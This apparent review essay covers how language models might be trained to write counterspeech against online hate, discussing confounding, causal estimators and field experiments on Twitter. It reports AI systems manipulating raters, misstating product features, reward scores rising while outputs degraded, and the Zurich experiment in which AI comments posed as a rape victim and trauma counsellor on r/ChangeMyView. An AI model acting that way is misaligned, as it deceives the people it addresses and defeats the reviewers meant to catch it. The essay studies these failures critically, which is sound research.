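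An F1 of 0.77 may not be good enough to train on, because the same model scored 0.73 when it saw only the hateful comment. Most of what it could predict therefore depended on who was being hateful, about what and in which community. That information doesn't help choose between two replies to the same comment, because it raises or lowers the forecast for both equally. The model scored 0.74 with the reply alone, but a reply also contains hints about the comment it answers. A fairer test would measure how often the model picks the better of two replies to one comment, which Song and colleagues do not report.

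### Why a good forecast can give bad advice

Song and colleagues found that replies with more aggressive language were more often followed by a hateful return, while replies with words associated with respect were more often followed by a non-hateful one. They suggest these findings could guide people and models in writing counterspeech. That would follow if the language caused the reaction, but people choose whom they answer and how, so the association may have other causes.

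Suppose that some threads are calm and others furious. The author returns with hate 10% of the time in calm threads and 50% of the time in furious ones, whatever anyone replies. Suppose also that 80% of polite replies appear in calm threads and 80% of sharp replies in furious ones. Then the author returns with hate after 18% of polite replies and 42% of sharp ones. A classifier trained on these conversations would correctly predict less hate after polite replies, and a model trained on its predictions would become more polite, but the amount of hate would not change.

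This is confounding: something outside the reply affects both which reply people write and what happens next. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, describe a similar trap. People who use hate speech are more likely to read hateful posts and more likely to rate them well, so a model trained on readers' ratings may learn that hate is popular. In the notation used earlier for effects, the classifier learns the left-hand side of this expression, while a developer needs the right-hand side:

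$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y \mid \text{received } y\,\big] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(y)\,\big]$$

The left side is the average outcome among people who happened to get reply $y$. The right side is the average if everyone got it. More context would narrow the difference. The classifiers of Hong and colleagues use only the comment and the reply. Cima and colleagues give their reply-writing model up to two earlier messages from the thread, and a classifier could use those too. But its input still wouldn't show that the two users had been arguing for months.

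Random assignment removes the problem, and Lin and colleagues show how to train on the results of an experiment. Let $P^R(y)$ be the probability that the experiment sent reply $y$, and $P^f(y)$ the probability that the model in training, $f$, would write it. The average outcome the model would produce is

$$V(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{P^f(y)}{P^R(y)}\,Y\right]$$

with the average taken over the people in the experiment. If an experiment sent each of five messages to a fifth of its users, and the new model would send one of them three-fifths of the time, the outcomes of the people who got that message count three times over. A developer can then adjust the model to improve $V(f)$.

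The formula works only for replies that the experiment could have sent. A language model can write endless new ones, and experimental results for five stock messages contain nothing about those. Lin and colleagues therefore add a second model, $\hat g$, which predicts the outcome of any text:

$$V(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P^R}\left[\frac{P^f(y)}{P^R(y)}\big(Y - \hat g(y)\big)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{P^f}\big[\hat g(y)\big]$$

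The last term uses the predictions uncorrected for the replies the new model would write. The other term corrects them using the experiment. The estimate is right on average even if $\hat g$ was trained on confounded data, provided that the experiment's probabilities are known and its replies overlap with the new model's.

This suggests a better design for counterspeech. A developer could train an outcome classifier on millions of Reddit conversations and use a much smaller field experiment to correct it. Bär and colleagues have shown that such an experiment is possible. They obtained ethics approval and checked by hand that each reply was appropriate. But the experiment would need to send replies varied enough to overlap with what the model might write.

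Training on what recipients do next would also need the right recipients. Lin and colleagues point out that ordinary crowdsourced ratings already come from a kind of randomised experiment, since the platform assigns texts to workers at random. Training on those ratings removes confounding, but it optimises the text's effect on a crowdworker's rating.

### Outcomes that are sparse or arrive late

Most hateful comments get little response. Yu and colleagues found 21,845 hateful comments among nearly 1.4 million Reddit comments. Each received 1.56 direct replies on average, and a reply was followed by an average of 2.36 further comments. Most of the conversations after a reply contained no uncivil comments. A developer who trains on such data therefore learns from the minority of threads that are eventful.

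Song and colleagues excluded replies that nobody followed up, reasoning that the topic may have been exhausted. But this also excludes any reply that ended an argument by being convincing. Hong and colleagues gave silence from the author a middling reward, so a model could score higher by drawing the author back into the thread than by persuading them to drop the subject.

Both studies also measure behaviour only within the thread. An author might return politely and post worse things elsewhere the next day, or leave angrily and never attack the group again. The Twitter experiments followed people for two to four weeks, which comes closer to measuring what a counterspeaker wants. Behaviour in the thread is a surrogate outcome, an easily obtained measure that stands in for the one that matters. Supporters of training on behaviour object that ratings are a poor substitute for effects, so they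 need to show that behaviour in the thread is a better one.

### Models trained on consequences elsewhere

A developer who can't wait for consequences could simulate them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLHS* for chatbots that advise shoppers. In ordinary training, a simulated customer rated the chatbot straight after the conversation. In their alternative, the customer rated it only after learning whether the product met their needs. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and simulated the outcome.

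They then tested both chatbots with 200 people, who each had to find a product with a particular feature. Utility ranged from −1 for buying a product without the feature to 1 for buying the cheapest product that had it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once the outcome was known (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
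| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots received almost identical immediate ratings, but one left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. In one example, it claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. This is strong evidence that similar immediate ratings can hide a large difference in consequences, and that simulating the consequences can reveal it.

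Counterspeech is harder to simulate than a purchase. A fixed table of product features determined whether a purchase was good, so the chatbot could not make it better by describing the product attractively. The effect of counterspeech depends on how people react to the words themselves, so a model could learn to write replies that persuade simulated people but not real ones. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) compares simulated users with three real episodes of hate spreading on the social network Bluesky and one harmless episode. Of the simulators tested, only the one with multiple language-model agents distinguished hateful from harmless content. That is encouraging, but it leaves the same doubt as the machine impersonators of pro-Russian users did.

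The best evidence for training on real behaviour comes from advertising. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model called AdLlama to rewrite advertisements. Facebook advertisers had often tried several texts with the same image and target audience, so the researchers could build about 7 million pairs of ads that differed only in their main text. They marked the text with the higher click rate in each pair as preferred, then trained a reward model on the pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss that developers use for raters' choices. Matching the ads this way avoids much of the confounding in Reddit conversations, though Facebook's delivery system may still have shown the two texts to different people.

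AdLlama's reward model picked the better text only 57% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Even so, in a ten-week randomised trial with 34,849 advertisers, those given AdLlama had a click rate 6.7% higher than those whose model had only imitated selected ads (about 3.3% versus 3.1%). So a weak outcome predictor can still improve real behaviour if its errors are mostly random and it has enough data. The trial had no group whose model was trained on raters' preferences, so it can't show that clicks are a better target than ratings.

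Jiang and colleagues ran into the other problems too. They used clicks because purchases, which advertisers care about more, were too rare to give a clear signal. When training went on too long, the reward model's scores kept rising while the texts became irrelevant or repetitive. Although the system trained on millions of comparisons of real behaviour, they still needed human raters to catch this. They chose when to stop training by checking against a second reward model, trained on different data, and by asking a few people which texts they preferred.

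They suggest continuing the process by feeding the results of the model's own ads back into training. For counterspeech, this would mean repeatedly sending new kinds of replies to people who post hate and keeping the ones that worked.

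## The case for limiting the means as well as measuring the effect

A training process that keeps whatever works will also keep effective lies. Suppose a language model answers an attack on Muslims with the lie "I'm a Muslim nurse, and posts like this make me scared to walk home." If the post's author then stops posting hate, a field experiment would count the reply as a success. Raters who assume that a nurse wrote it would probably like it too.

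On the third view, developers should rule out some replies no matter how well they score or work. Deceptive replies are the clearest case, but a reply can also work by frightening its recipient into silence. People who hold this view still want field experiments, because an honest reply can make things worse.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Researchers do not agree on a definition of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four properties that existing definitions draw on. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. It has intent, in a thin sense, if its behaviour looks like planning towards an objective rather than an accident. Its influence is covert to the degree that people don't know how it is trying to change them. Finally, the influence may harm them.

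Any model trained on recipients' behaviour has an incentive to manipulate them, because it earns reward by changing what they do. A model trained on ratings has a similar incentive to manipulate its raters. Carroll and colleagues point out that, without constraints, training on approval rewards a model for winning approval by any means. They cite the suggestion that chatbots sound authoritative even when wrong because that tone fools raters.

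Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion mainly in being covert. For Carroll and colleagues, influence is persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents to it, and coercion if they know about it but don't assent. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them. Manipulation doesn't require lies, though. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about recent crashes that really happened.

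A workable definition for counterspeech is that a reply manipulates its recipient if it depends on the recipient not realising how it influences them. The definition doesn't require harm, because people disagree about which influences are harmful and a lie can leave someone better off. It doesn't require intent either, because intent is hard to establish for a language model.

| Reply | Category | Reason |
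|---|---|---|
| A link to studies of what migrants pay in tax | Persuasion | The author can read the studies and reject them |
| True crime figures that leave out the overall trend | Manipulation | It works only if the author doesn't notice what is missing |
| "As a Muslim, this hurts me", from a language model | Manipulation | The speaker doesn't exist |
| "Delete this or I'll send it to your employer" | Coercion | The author understands the threat and has one acceptable choice |
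| "remember that your friends and family can see this tweet too" | Disputed | It is true and open, but works through fear or shame |

The last row matters most in practice. A ban on frightening people might rule out the generic warnings that Bär and colleagues found effective. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which give people no new information but don't seem clearly manipulative. A reminder that relatives can read a public post seems similar. A better rule would allow a warning only if the danger is real and the replier isn't the one creating it. Under that rule, a warning about legal action would be acceptable only if the post could lead to it.

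Covertness isn't a perfect test either. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts it as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires. An open threat, for instance, isn't covert, but few people would want a model to make one.

### Standards that fit the role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) offers a more general reason to limit the means. It argues that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to the role it performs for someone, and that raters' preferences are only evidence of what those standards are. When a rater marks down an insulting reply, the rating helps a model learn a standard such as harmlessness, but the rater's dislike isn't what makes insults wrong.

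A charity worker who wins a client's trust by inventing an assault has broken the standards of the job, even if the client is grateful. If the same standards apply to a model that writes counterspeech, the reply with the invented nurse fails them, and its popularity with raters doesn't count in its favour.

A defender of preference training could reply that this only renames preferences, since most people would prefer counterspeakers not to lie, and a developer can collect that preference like any other. The training data might even be identical, but the two accounts differ when ratings and standards conflict. Raters who like the nurse can't be mistaken if preferences are the target, but if preferences are evidence about a standard, those raters have made an error and the developer should correct it.

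Deciding whose standards apply is harder. The argument concerns a system that serves one person, and in counterspeech that person is whoever sends the reply. But the recipient never asked for help, and the group under attack also has a stake, so the role would have to include duties to outsiders, as a journalist's does. Calling a model a counterspeaker also doesn't settle what it may do, because people disagree about what the role permits, including whether it allows sarcasm or shaming.

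### The r/ChangeMyView experiment

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their view, they award its writer a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to try to earn deltas without telling anyone on the forum.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract, describes three ways of writing replies. In the generic condition, models received only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first inferred the gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics of the post's author from their last 100 posts and comments. For the "community aligned" condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on comments that had earned deltas. They assigned each post to a condition at random. The models then wrote 16 candidate replies, and a language-model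 judge picked one through a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful or unethical content.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

These rates cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts commented on, because the researchers discarded posts that were later deleted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8%, though these totals don't appear in the abstract. Even if none of the discarded posts had produced a delta, the AI rate would have been about 7%, more than twice the human rate.

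The comparison with humans wasn't randomised, because human users chose which posts to answer. A delta can also mean several things. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes full reversals, modified views and concessions, where someone acknowledges a good point without changing their mind. In an exchange that the Zurich researchers reproduce, one person gave a delta for "factors that I previously ignored". The abstract doesn't report whether anyone's view stayed changed.

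The model that had learned from successful comments did about half as well as the other two conditions, which is some evidence against training on what recipients do. It isn't a clean test of that kind of training, though, because the other two conditions used a mixture of three language models.

The invented identities caused the scandal. The forum's moderators found comments in which the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. The model labelled 43% as claiming a social, professional or personal identity and 65% as appealing to first-hand experience. They checked 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors.

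The released data doesn't show which condition produced which comment. But if each condition supplied about a third of the comments, personalisation can't account for all the identity claims. Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether comments with invented identities earned more deltas, so the lies may not be what persuaded people.

These comments got past a judge model that ranked them, a researcher who reviewed them and, in many cases, the person they were meant to persuade. That is good evidence that neither judged quality nor a recipient's response reliably exposes deception.

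The case also shows a gap in the usual definition of persuasion. The forum's users knew that commenters wanted to change their minds, and had asked them to try. They didn't know that a machine was writing, that it had made up its personal history or, in the personalised condition, that another machine had profiled them. Carroll and colleagues leave open which of these facts a person must know. Under the definition used here, a comment was manipulative if it relied on an invented experience to persuade.

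### How the moderators and the university responded

The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after finishing the study. The moderators told the forum on 26 April in a post archived by the AI Incident Database as *META* (2025). They wrote that the forum forbids undisclosed AI and that they would have refused permission. They also complained that the ethics commission had approved "values based arguments" and that the researchers had then switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

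The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes information scientist Casey Fiesler calling the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots.

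The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but described the risks as minimal and said that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing legal demands.

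The researchers eventually apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data, as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports. The university said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities in advance.

According to the instructions for the profiling model, which 404 Media also printed, the users had given informed consent and the model didn't need to worry about ethics or privacy. In fact, neither the users nor the moderators had consented. A limit that exists only in a model's training can fail when the operator lies to the model, so someone outside the model has to enforce it as well.

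### How much effectiveness honesty costs

If honest replies work about as well as dishonest ones, ruling out dishonest replies would reduce effectiveness only a little. The best evidence comes from politics and conspiracy theories, so it may not apply to people who post hate.

Hiding an attempt to persuade doesn't seem to make it more effective. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 SD. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' attitudes by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. The two groups probably heard very different amounts of argument, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy. Still, developers have little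 reason to think stealth is powerful enough to be worth keeping.

Developers face a greater temptation to allow false content. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a language model that argued for or against it. Models that were free to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy also rated the model as more informative and more collaborative than did people who heard the case against it. A developer who checked only the ratings or how far beliefs moved would have found little wrong with the misleading version.

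A simple instruction to give only accurate information made the model far worse at promoting conspiracies. For counterspeech, a developer would also need to know how much the same instruction weakens well-intentioned replies. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* is encouraging because it reports that fact-based conversations with a chatbot durably reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and made participants more favourable towards Jews. But the participants had agreed to a conversation, unlike someone who gets a reply on Twitter.

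Current models don't seem to need a false biography to be persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters, professional canvassers and others in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, and raised nearly three times as much for charity as the canvassers. The AI systems' advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

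The information has to be true, though, and a model under pressure to persuade may make false claims. Obermaier and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues in which about a third of the checkable claims from the most persuasive model were misinformation. A rule against invented people would therefore still allow a lot of misinformation unless developers also checked facts.

Telling people that a machine wrote the reply may also do little to weaken its effect. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a German experiment in which an AI label on a nutrition text barely changed how readers rated it. However, only about 42% of those who saw the labelled text reported that it had mentioned a source, and a label cannot affect readers who don't notice it. Hateful posters might also react more strongly to a label than people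 reading about nutrition, especially if the reply contains a claim to care about them.

### Disclosure, human control and the people attacked

Obermaier and colleagues, whose report came out of a workshop of researchers and practitioners, give the fullest recommendations on how AI should be used in counterspeech. They want it to help human counterspeakers, not replace them. In their "machine-in-the-loop" arrangement, software may suggest wording but a person decides what to say. They would have AI help with logical arguments and patiently point out contradictions, and leave empathy and solidarity to people.

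Part of their reason is effectiveness, since people tend to rate AI-written messages as less empathic. Honesty is another good reason for the same division, because a language model can't truthfully write that a post hurts, as a Muslim volunteer can.

Human control can easily become a formality. Obermaier and colleagues warn that people may accept a machine's suggestions without thinking, and advise them to read a message aloud or imagine sending it to a beloved relative. In Zurich, a person reviewed every comment, yet one written in the voice of an invented rape survivor was still posted. Human review achieves little if the reviewer has no clear rule to apply or has a stake in sending the message.

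They are less definite about disclosure. They say that counterspeech must require transparency and user consent, but not how much AI help a message may contain before it needs a label. Consent is also an odd requirement for a rebuttal, because human counterspeakers don't ask permission before disagreeing with someone, and a person who posts hate in public can't expect to veto the replies. It seems more reasonable to require that recipients can find out whether a machine is replying and are free to ignore it. Researchers who study those recipients owe them more than this, because the researchers also collect data on how people behave.

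Much of the report concerns harm to people under attack. A reply may provoke the perpetrator into abusing the target or the replier more fiercely. The target may also see it as a shallow show of sympathy for the perpetrator, which is a real danger with the bridge-building reply because it began by sympathising with the post's author. Obermaier and colleagues recommend involving the most affected communities in designing these tools and allowing regular independent audits.

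There is evidence that automatic detectors label Black Americans' speech as offensive more often than white Americans'. A system that replied to everything its detector flagged could therefore lecture the people it was supposed to defend. Limiting the wording of replies would not prevent this, so limits on the means also have to cover who receives a reply.

These recommendations are the judgement of a group of experts, and the report doesn't test whether following them improves outcomes. Some could make a charity less effective. For example, a charity can't answer nearly as many posts if a person has to approve every reply.

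### Who sets the limits

In the Zurich case, the forum had a clear rule against undisclosed AI, and the ethics committee gave sound advice. But the researchers, who wanted the results, made the decision and judged for themselves what was harmful. Limits need to come from someone who doesn't gain by breaking them and who has the power to refuse permission.

The law can set some limits on the means. Jaidka and Ahmed note that the European Union's AI Act prohibits purposefully manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and impair informed decisions. That would be a demanding test to apply to one reply on social media, and it doesn't settle whether a model may remind someone that their family is reading. Platforms, charities and members of the groups under attack would have to decide such cases, and they won't always agree.

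Someone must then check the replies, so raters are needed again. They now answer narrower questions, such as whether a reply claims personal experience, instead of guessing how a stranger will behave. Such a claim is always false when a language model wrote the reply, so a rater needn't investigate it. Another model could do most of the checking.

Rules about emotion are harder to apply. Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model label eight kinds of flawed reasoning in the Zurich comments, and two people checked a sample. After revisions to its instructions, the model matched their labels about 95% of the time, but this is an upper bound because the revisions were based on the same sample. The two people disagreed most about whether a comment substituted emotion for argument. Raters will probably be better at spotting a false claim to be a nurse than at deciding when a warning is too frightening.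 Limiting frightening warnings would therefore still depend on rater approval, with many of the same problems.

Limits on the means can also leave other people worse off. If the invented nurse halved the abuse that a Muslim woman receives, the woman could fairly ask why her attacker's interest in not being deceived should outweigh her interest in being left alone. One answer is that the deception can harm her too, because people who learn that some Muslim nurses online are machines have a reason to doubt her when she describes her own life. How much this matters depends on how often people find out and how far their distrust spreads, which researchers could measure. Anyone who opposes deception only because it backfires needs those measurements, unlike someone who thinks it wrong to lie even to a person who posts hate.

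## Human-written messages tested on people who posted hate

Training a model on measured effects requires an effect that replicates when researchers send similar messages to other people. Some messages must also work better than others, because preference training learns only from differences between replies. Five large field experiments used human-written messages. In four, researchers replied to people who had posted hate on Twitter. The fifth had by far the most participants, but it tested video adverts.

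### When the sender's identity matters

Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, kept the wording of the reply fixed and varied the sender. The recipients were 242 white men who had tweeted a racist slur for Black people at another user in 2015 and used offensive words in at least 3% of their tweets. Munger read each exchange to exclude friends who were apparently joking. The reply began "Hey man" and reminded the user that real people "are hurt when you harass them with that kind of language."

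Munger sent the messages from fake accounts with cartoon profile pictures that differed only in skin colour, and with names that sounded white or Black. Some accounts had at most 10 followers, and others had 500 to 550, which he had bought. He randomly assigned each man to receive a message from one of these four kinds of account or no message.

Only messages from a white man with many followers clearly reduced use of the slur. Compared with the control group, his recipients used it 0.26 fewer times a day in the first week, 0.16 fewer over two weeks and 0.11 fewer over a month. Across the 50 men in this group, that came to an estimated 186 fewer uses in the month. After two months, Munger could no longer detect an effect.

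Each group had only about 50 people, and the other three senders also produced reductions, though none was statistically significant. A significant result for only one sender doesn't prove that the senders differ. Munger also counted users who stopped tweeting or disappeared as no longer using the slur, which makes the reduction look larger in groups that lost more people. The group with the significant result lost 18% of its users, compared with 4% of those who heard from a Black man with many followers. Assuming instead that the missing users hadn't changed made the estimates slightly smaller but didn't change the pattern.

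The reply may have backfired for some people. Among the 84 men who showed their real name or face, no sender reduced use of the slur, and messages from a Black man with few followers increased it by 0.28 uses a day in the first week. Munger had predicted that anonymous users would be harder to influence. But the 84 men were spread over five groups, so the increase is based on fewer than about 20 men per group.

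In *#No2Sectarianism* (2020), Siegel and Badaan also found that a message needed endorsement from the right authority. In early 2018, they studied 957 Twitter users, mostly in the Gulf states, who had used slurs against Shia Muslims, and replied to some of them. One version of the reply mentioned no shared identity. The others appealed to a shared Arab or religious identity, each with or without an endorsement from elites.

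Only the religious appeal with an endorsement reduced anti-Shia tweets, and it did so in every period measured, from the first day to the end of the month. Neither the same appeal without the endorsement nor an endorsed appeal to Arab identity had a clear effect. Siegel and Badaan suggest that religious elites act as "social referents", people whom others watch to learn what behaviour is acceptable.

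The estimated effect is surprisingly large for one tweet from a stranger. Between days 15 and 30, the count of anti-Shia tweets among users who got the endorsed religious message fell by 6.4 relative to the control group. The average user had sent only 4.9 such tweets in the matching period beforehand. Since the control group's count rose by 1.8, the treated users' count must have fallen by about 4.6, so either they almost stopped or they had started well above average. Even in a model that adjusts for how much each user had tweeted before, the estimates imply reductions of roughly 50% to 75%.

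Siegel and Badaan lost 162 users by the end of the month, but the estimate only shrinks from 6.4 to 5.2 tweets if they count those users as sending none. The result also holds when they leave out any single day of the experiment.

They found no significant effect among users in Yemen, Syria and Iraq in the first two weeks, and wonder whether criticism on Twitter is too weak to matter to people living through sectarian war. But the estimates for those countries were similar in size to those for the Gulf, at 6.2 and 6.7 fewer tweets in the last period. The experiment included fewer than 200 users in the three countries, too few to show that they responded differently.

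The recipient's network may matter more. On the first day, the reply that mentioned no shared identity reduced anti-Shia tweets by about 0.9 among users with few friends who posted such content, but increased them by about 0.6 among users with many such friends. If this pattern is real, a message could help with some people and provoke others even when its average effect is near zero. However, the pattern comes from one of many subgroup comparisons, and nobody has yet replicated it.

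Siegel and Badaan also ran a survey experiment in Lebanon with a nationally representative sample of 500 people. The endorsed religious message did best, as it had in the field experiment, and people who saw it rated sectarian tweets less favourably. An appeal to national identity without an endorsement made the ratings *more* favourable. The agreement between the two experiments is encouraging for anyone who hopes to test messages by survey. However, respondents rated the hateful tweets, not the quality of the messages opposing them.

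In both of these experiments, similar text had different results depending on who sent or endorsed it. This is a problem for training a model on text alone, because the DPO loss includes only the post and the reply. If a developer pooled results from several senders, the label on each reply would reflect an average across them. Adding a description of the sender to the prompt would fix this in principle, but the developer would need enough data for every kind of sender.

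Munger's result would also be hard to reproduce honestly. The successful sender was an invented white man with purchased followers, and a language model that posed as him would break any rule against false identities. The endorsed religious message is easier to send honestly, since a charity could ask a real cleric to support it.

### Empathy messages from a neutral account

In *Don't @ Me*, a later experiment on abusive political arguments before the 2016 US election, Munger (2021) found that messages with a moral appeal reduced incivility more than messages without one.

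Hangartner and colleagues mainly asked whether the wording of a reply changes its effect. Between November 2020 and January 2021, they used six accounts to reply to people who had posted xenophobic or racist tweets in English. Each account had about 100 followers and showed no sign of gender, ethnicity or nationality. The final sample had 259 people assigned to an empathy-based reply, 269 to a warning that friends and family could see the tweet, 284 to a humorous animal picture, and 538 to no reply.

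Empathy did best, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests:

| Outcome over four weeks | Effect of empathy | p-value | p-value adjusted for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the original tweet | +0.21 SD (8.4 percentage points) | 0.009 | 0.053 |
| Number of xenophobic tweets | −0.10 SD (1.3 tweets) | 0.056 | 0.112 |
| Number of all tweets | −0.13 SD (91.6 tweets) | 0.039 | 0.112 |

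A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the message had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The adjustment is necessary because someone who tests six outcomes has a good chance of finding a significant result by luck. After the adjustment, none of the three results meets the usual threshold, although deletion comes very close. The other three outcomes, including the share of a user's tweets that were xenophobic, showed no significant change.

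Hangartner and colleagues also tested several outcomes jointly, and could reject the idea that empathy had no effect on any of them (p = 0.017). They couldn't reject it for humour or warnings. This is decent evidence that empathy had some effect, but there is less evidence about what that effect was. The estimate was 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets, but the true effect could plausibly have been anything from 2.7 fewer to 0.1 more. Hangartner and colleagues had registered a hypothesis about the share of tweets that were xenophobic, and hadn't planned to analyse the number separately.

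People who got the empathy message tweeted less about everything, so a drop in their number of xenophobic tweets doesn't necessarily mean a drop in the share of their tweets that were xenophobic. Xenophobic tweets made up only about 1.4% of the overall reduction. The message may have led people to tweet less without making their remaining tweets less hostile. Hangartner and colleagues ask future researchers to look for such "chilling" effects.

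Campaign groups widely use humour and warnings, and the researchers had modelled their messages on current practice, so they were disappointed that neither approach had a consistent effect. But with fewer than 300 people per message, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. It also doesn't establish that empathy works better than warnings. When Bär and colleagues later tested both, only generic warnings clearly worked.

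*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analyses more than 130,000 ordinary discussions on German Twitter over four years from 2015, and its results point to yet another style. The least hate followed replies that gave a plain opinion without insults, even when the opinion wasn't factual. Sarcasm sometimes helped too, especially when organised extremist groups were present. The researchers matched similar tweets to make the comparisons fairer, but calm replies may still have gone to calmer discussions.

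### Perspective messages and the replies they drew

Several of the same researchers ran a larger experiment a year later. Gennaro and colleagues studied 2,102 users, most of them probably in the United States, who had each posted a xenophobic tweet between November 2021 and January 2022. They compared three ways of getting someone to consider the target's point of view:

- 337 people got a request to imagine being the target, such as "Consider how hurtful it would be if you were" a member of the group they had attacked.
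- 357 people got a request to recall an attack on themselves and to compare it with what the target must feel.
- 399 people got a report that a friend or colleague from the targeted group had received tweets like theirs, and that "they hurt every time".

Another 377 people got a message of disapproval with no change of perspective, and 632 got no message. The senders were again anonymous, with a distant silhouette as a profile picture, but this time each had about 900 purchased followers.

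In the control group, 5.1% of users deleted their tweet, compared with 8.7% of those who got any of the three perspective messages. That is an increase of 0.14 SD, or about one extra deletion for every 28 messages. The p-value was 0.003 before adjustment and 0.012 after it, which is firmer evidence on deletion than Hangartner and colleagues found. Among users who got the disapproval message, 6.6% deleted their tweet, but the difference from the control group could easily be chance.

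The evidence on later hate is less clear. Over the next four weeks, xenophobic tweets made up 0.6% of what the control group posted and 0.3% of what people posted after a perspective message. So few tweets were xenophobic that this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.178). The share after a disapproval message was also 0.3%, with a slightly lower p-value (0.093), so this outcome gives no reason to prefer perspective messages to simple disapproval.

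Bystanders also seem to have reacted. Xenophobic tweets averaged 1.98 likes in the control group and 0.91 when a perspective message appeared underneath. Gennaro and colleagues counted deleted tweets as having no likes, so deletions explain some of the fall. But if the extra deleted tweets had a typical number of likes, deleting them would have lowered the average by only about 4%. The fall in likes is uncertain, because its p-value rises from 0.040 to 0.080 after adjustment. Retweets also fell, but not significantly.

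The senders got 418 replies from the people they had challenged. Two researchers read them all and classified 13 as apologetic, 225 as neutral, and 180 as doubling down on the xenophobic message or attacking the sender. No type of message clearly drew more attacks than another.

Deletions went up, and there was no sign that people posted more hate afterwards, though someone who saw only those replies would probably conclude that counterspeech had failed. About 30% of the recipients in Munger's experiment also replied, some by calling the sender the slur they had just been asked not to use. Munger suspects that this retaliation hid part of the effect in the first week.

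This complicates the approach of Hong and colleagues, who gave their lowest reward to replies that seemed likely to make the person who posted hate come back with more. If some people respond angrily to the sender but then behave better elsewhere, that reward would train a model to avoid replies that work. This is only a possibility, because the published averages don't show whether the people who responded angrily were among those who later improved. A developer could check by linking each person's response to their later posts.

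Gennaro and colleagues left out 339 accounts that they couldn't follow to the end, including 253 that Twitter suspended. Slightly fewer accounts disappeared among people who got the report from a friend, but the results hold when the researchers include the missing accounts with a fixed value for each outcome.

### Celebrity adverts in Nigeria

All of these experiments had at most a couple of thousand participants, which makes small effects hard to detect. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) had 73,136 participants, but it tested a video that the researchers paid to place in people's feeds on X, not replies. People were shown the video whether or not they had just posted something hateful.

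The participants were Nigerian users who had posted, reposted or liked at least two posts that a classifier had marked as hatred of a Nigerian ethnic group. A hand check of 50 of them suggested that about 80% had clearly engaged in ethnic hate. In the 42-second video, seven singers, actors and comedians from different ethnic groups asked viewers to "stop posting hate to other ethnic groups", which they said "contributes to violence and makes us all less safe". The campaign ran for 20 weeks from November 2023.

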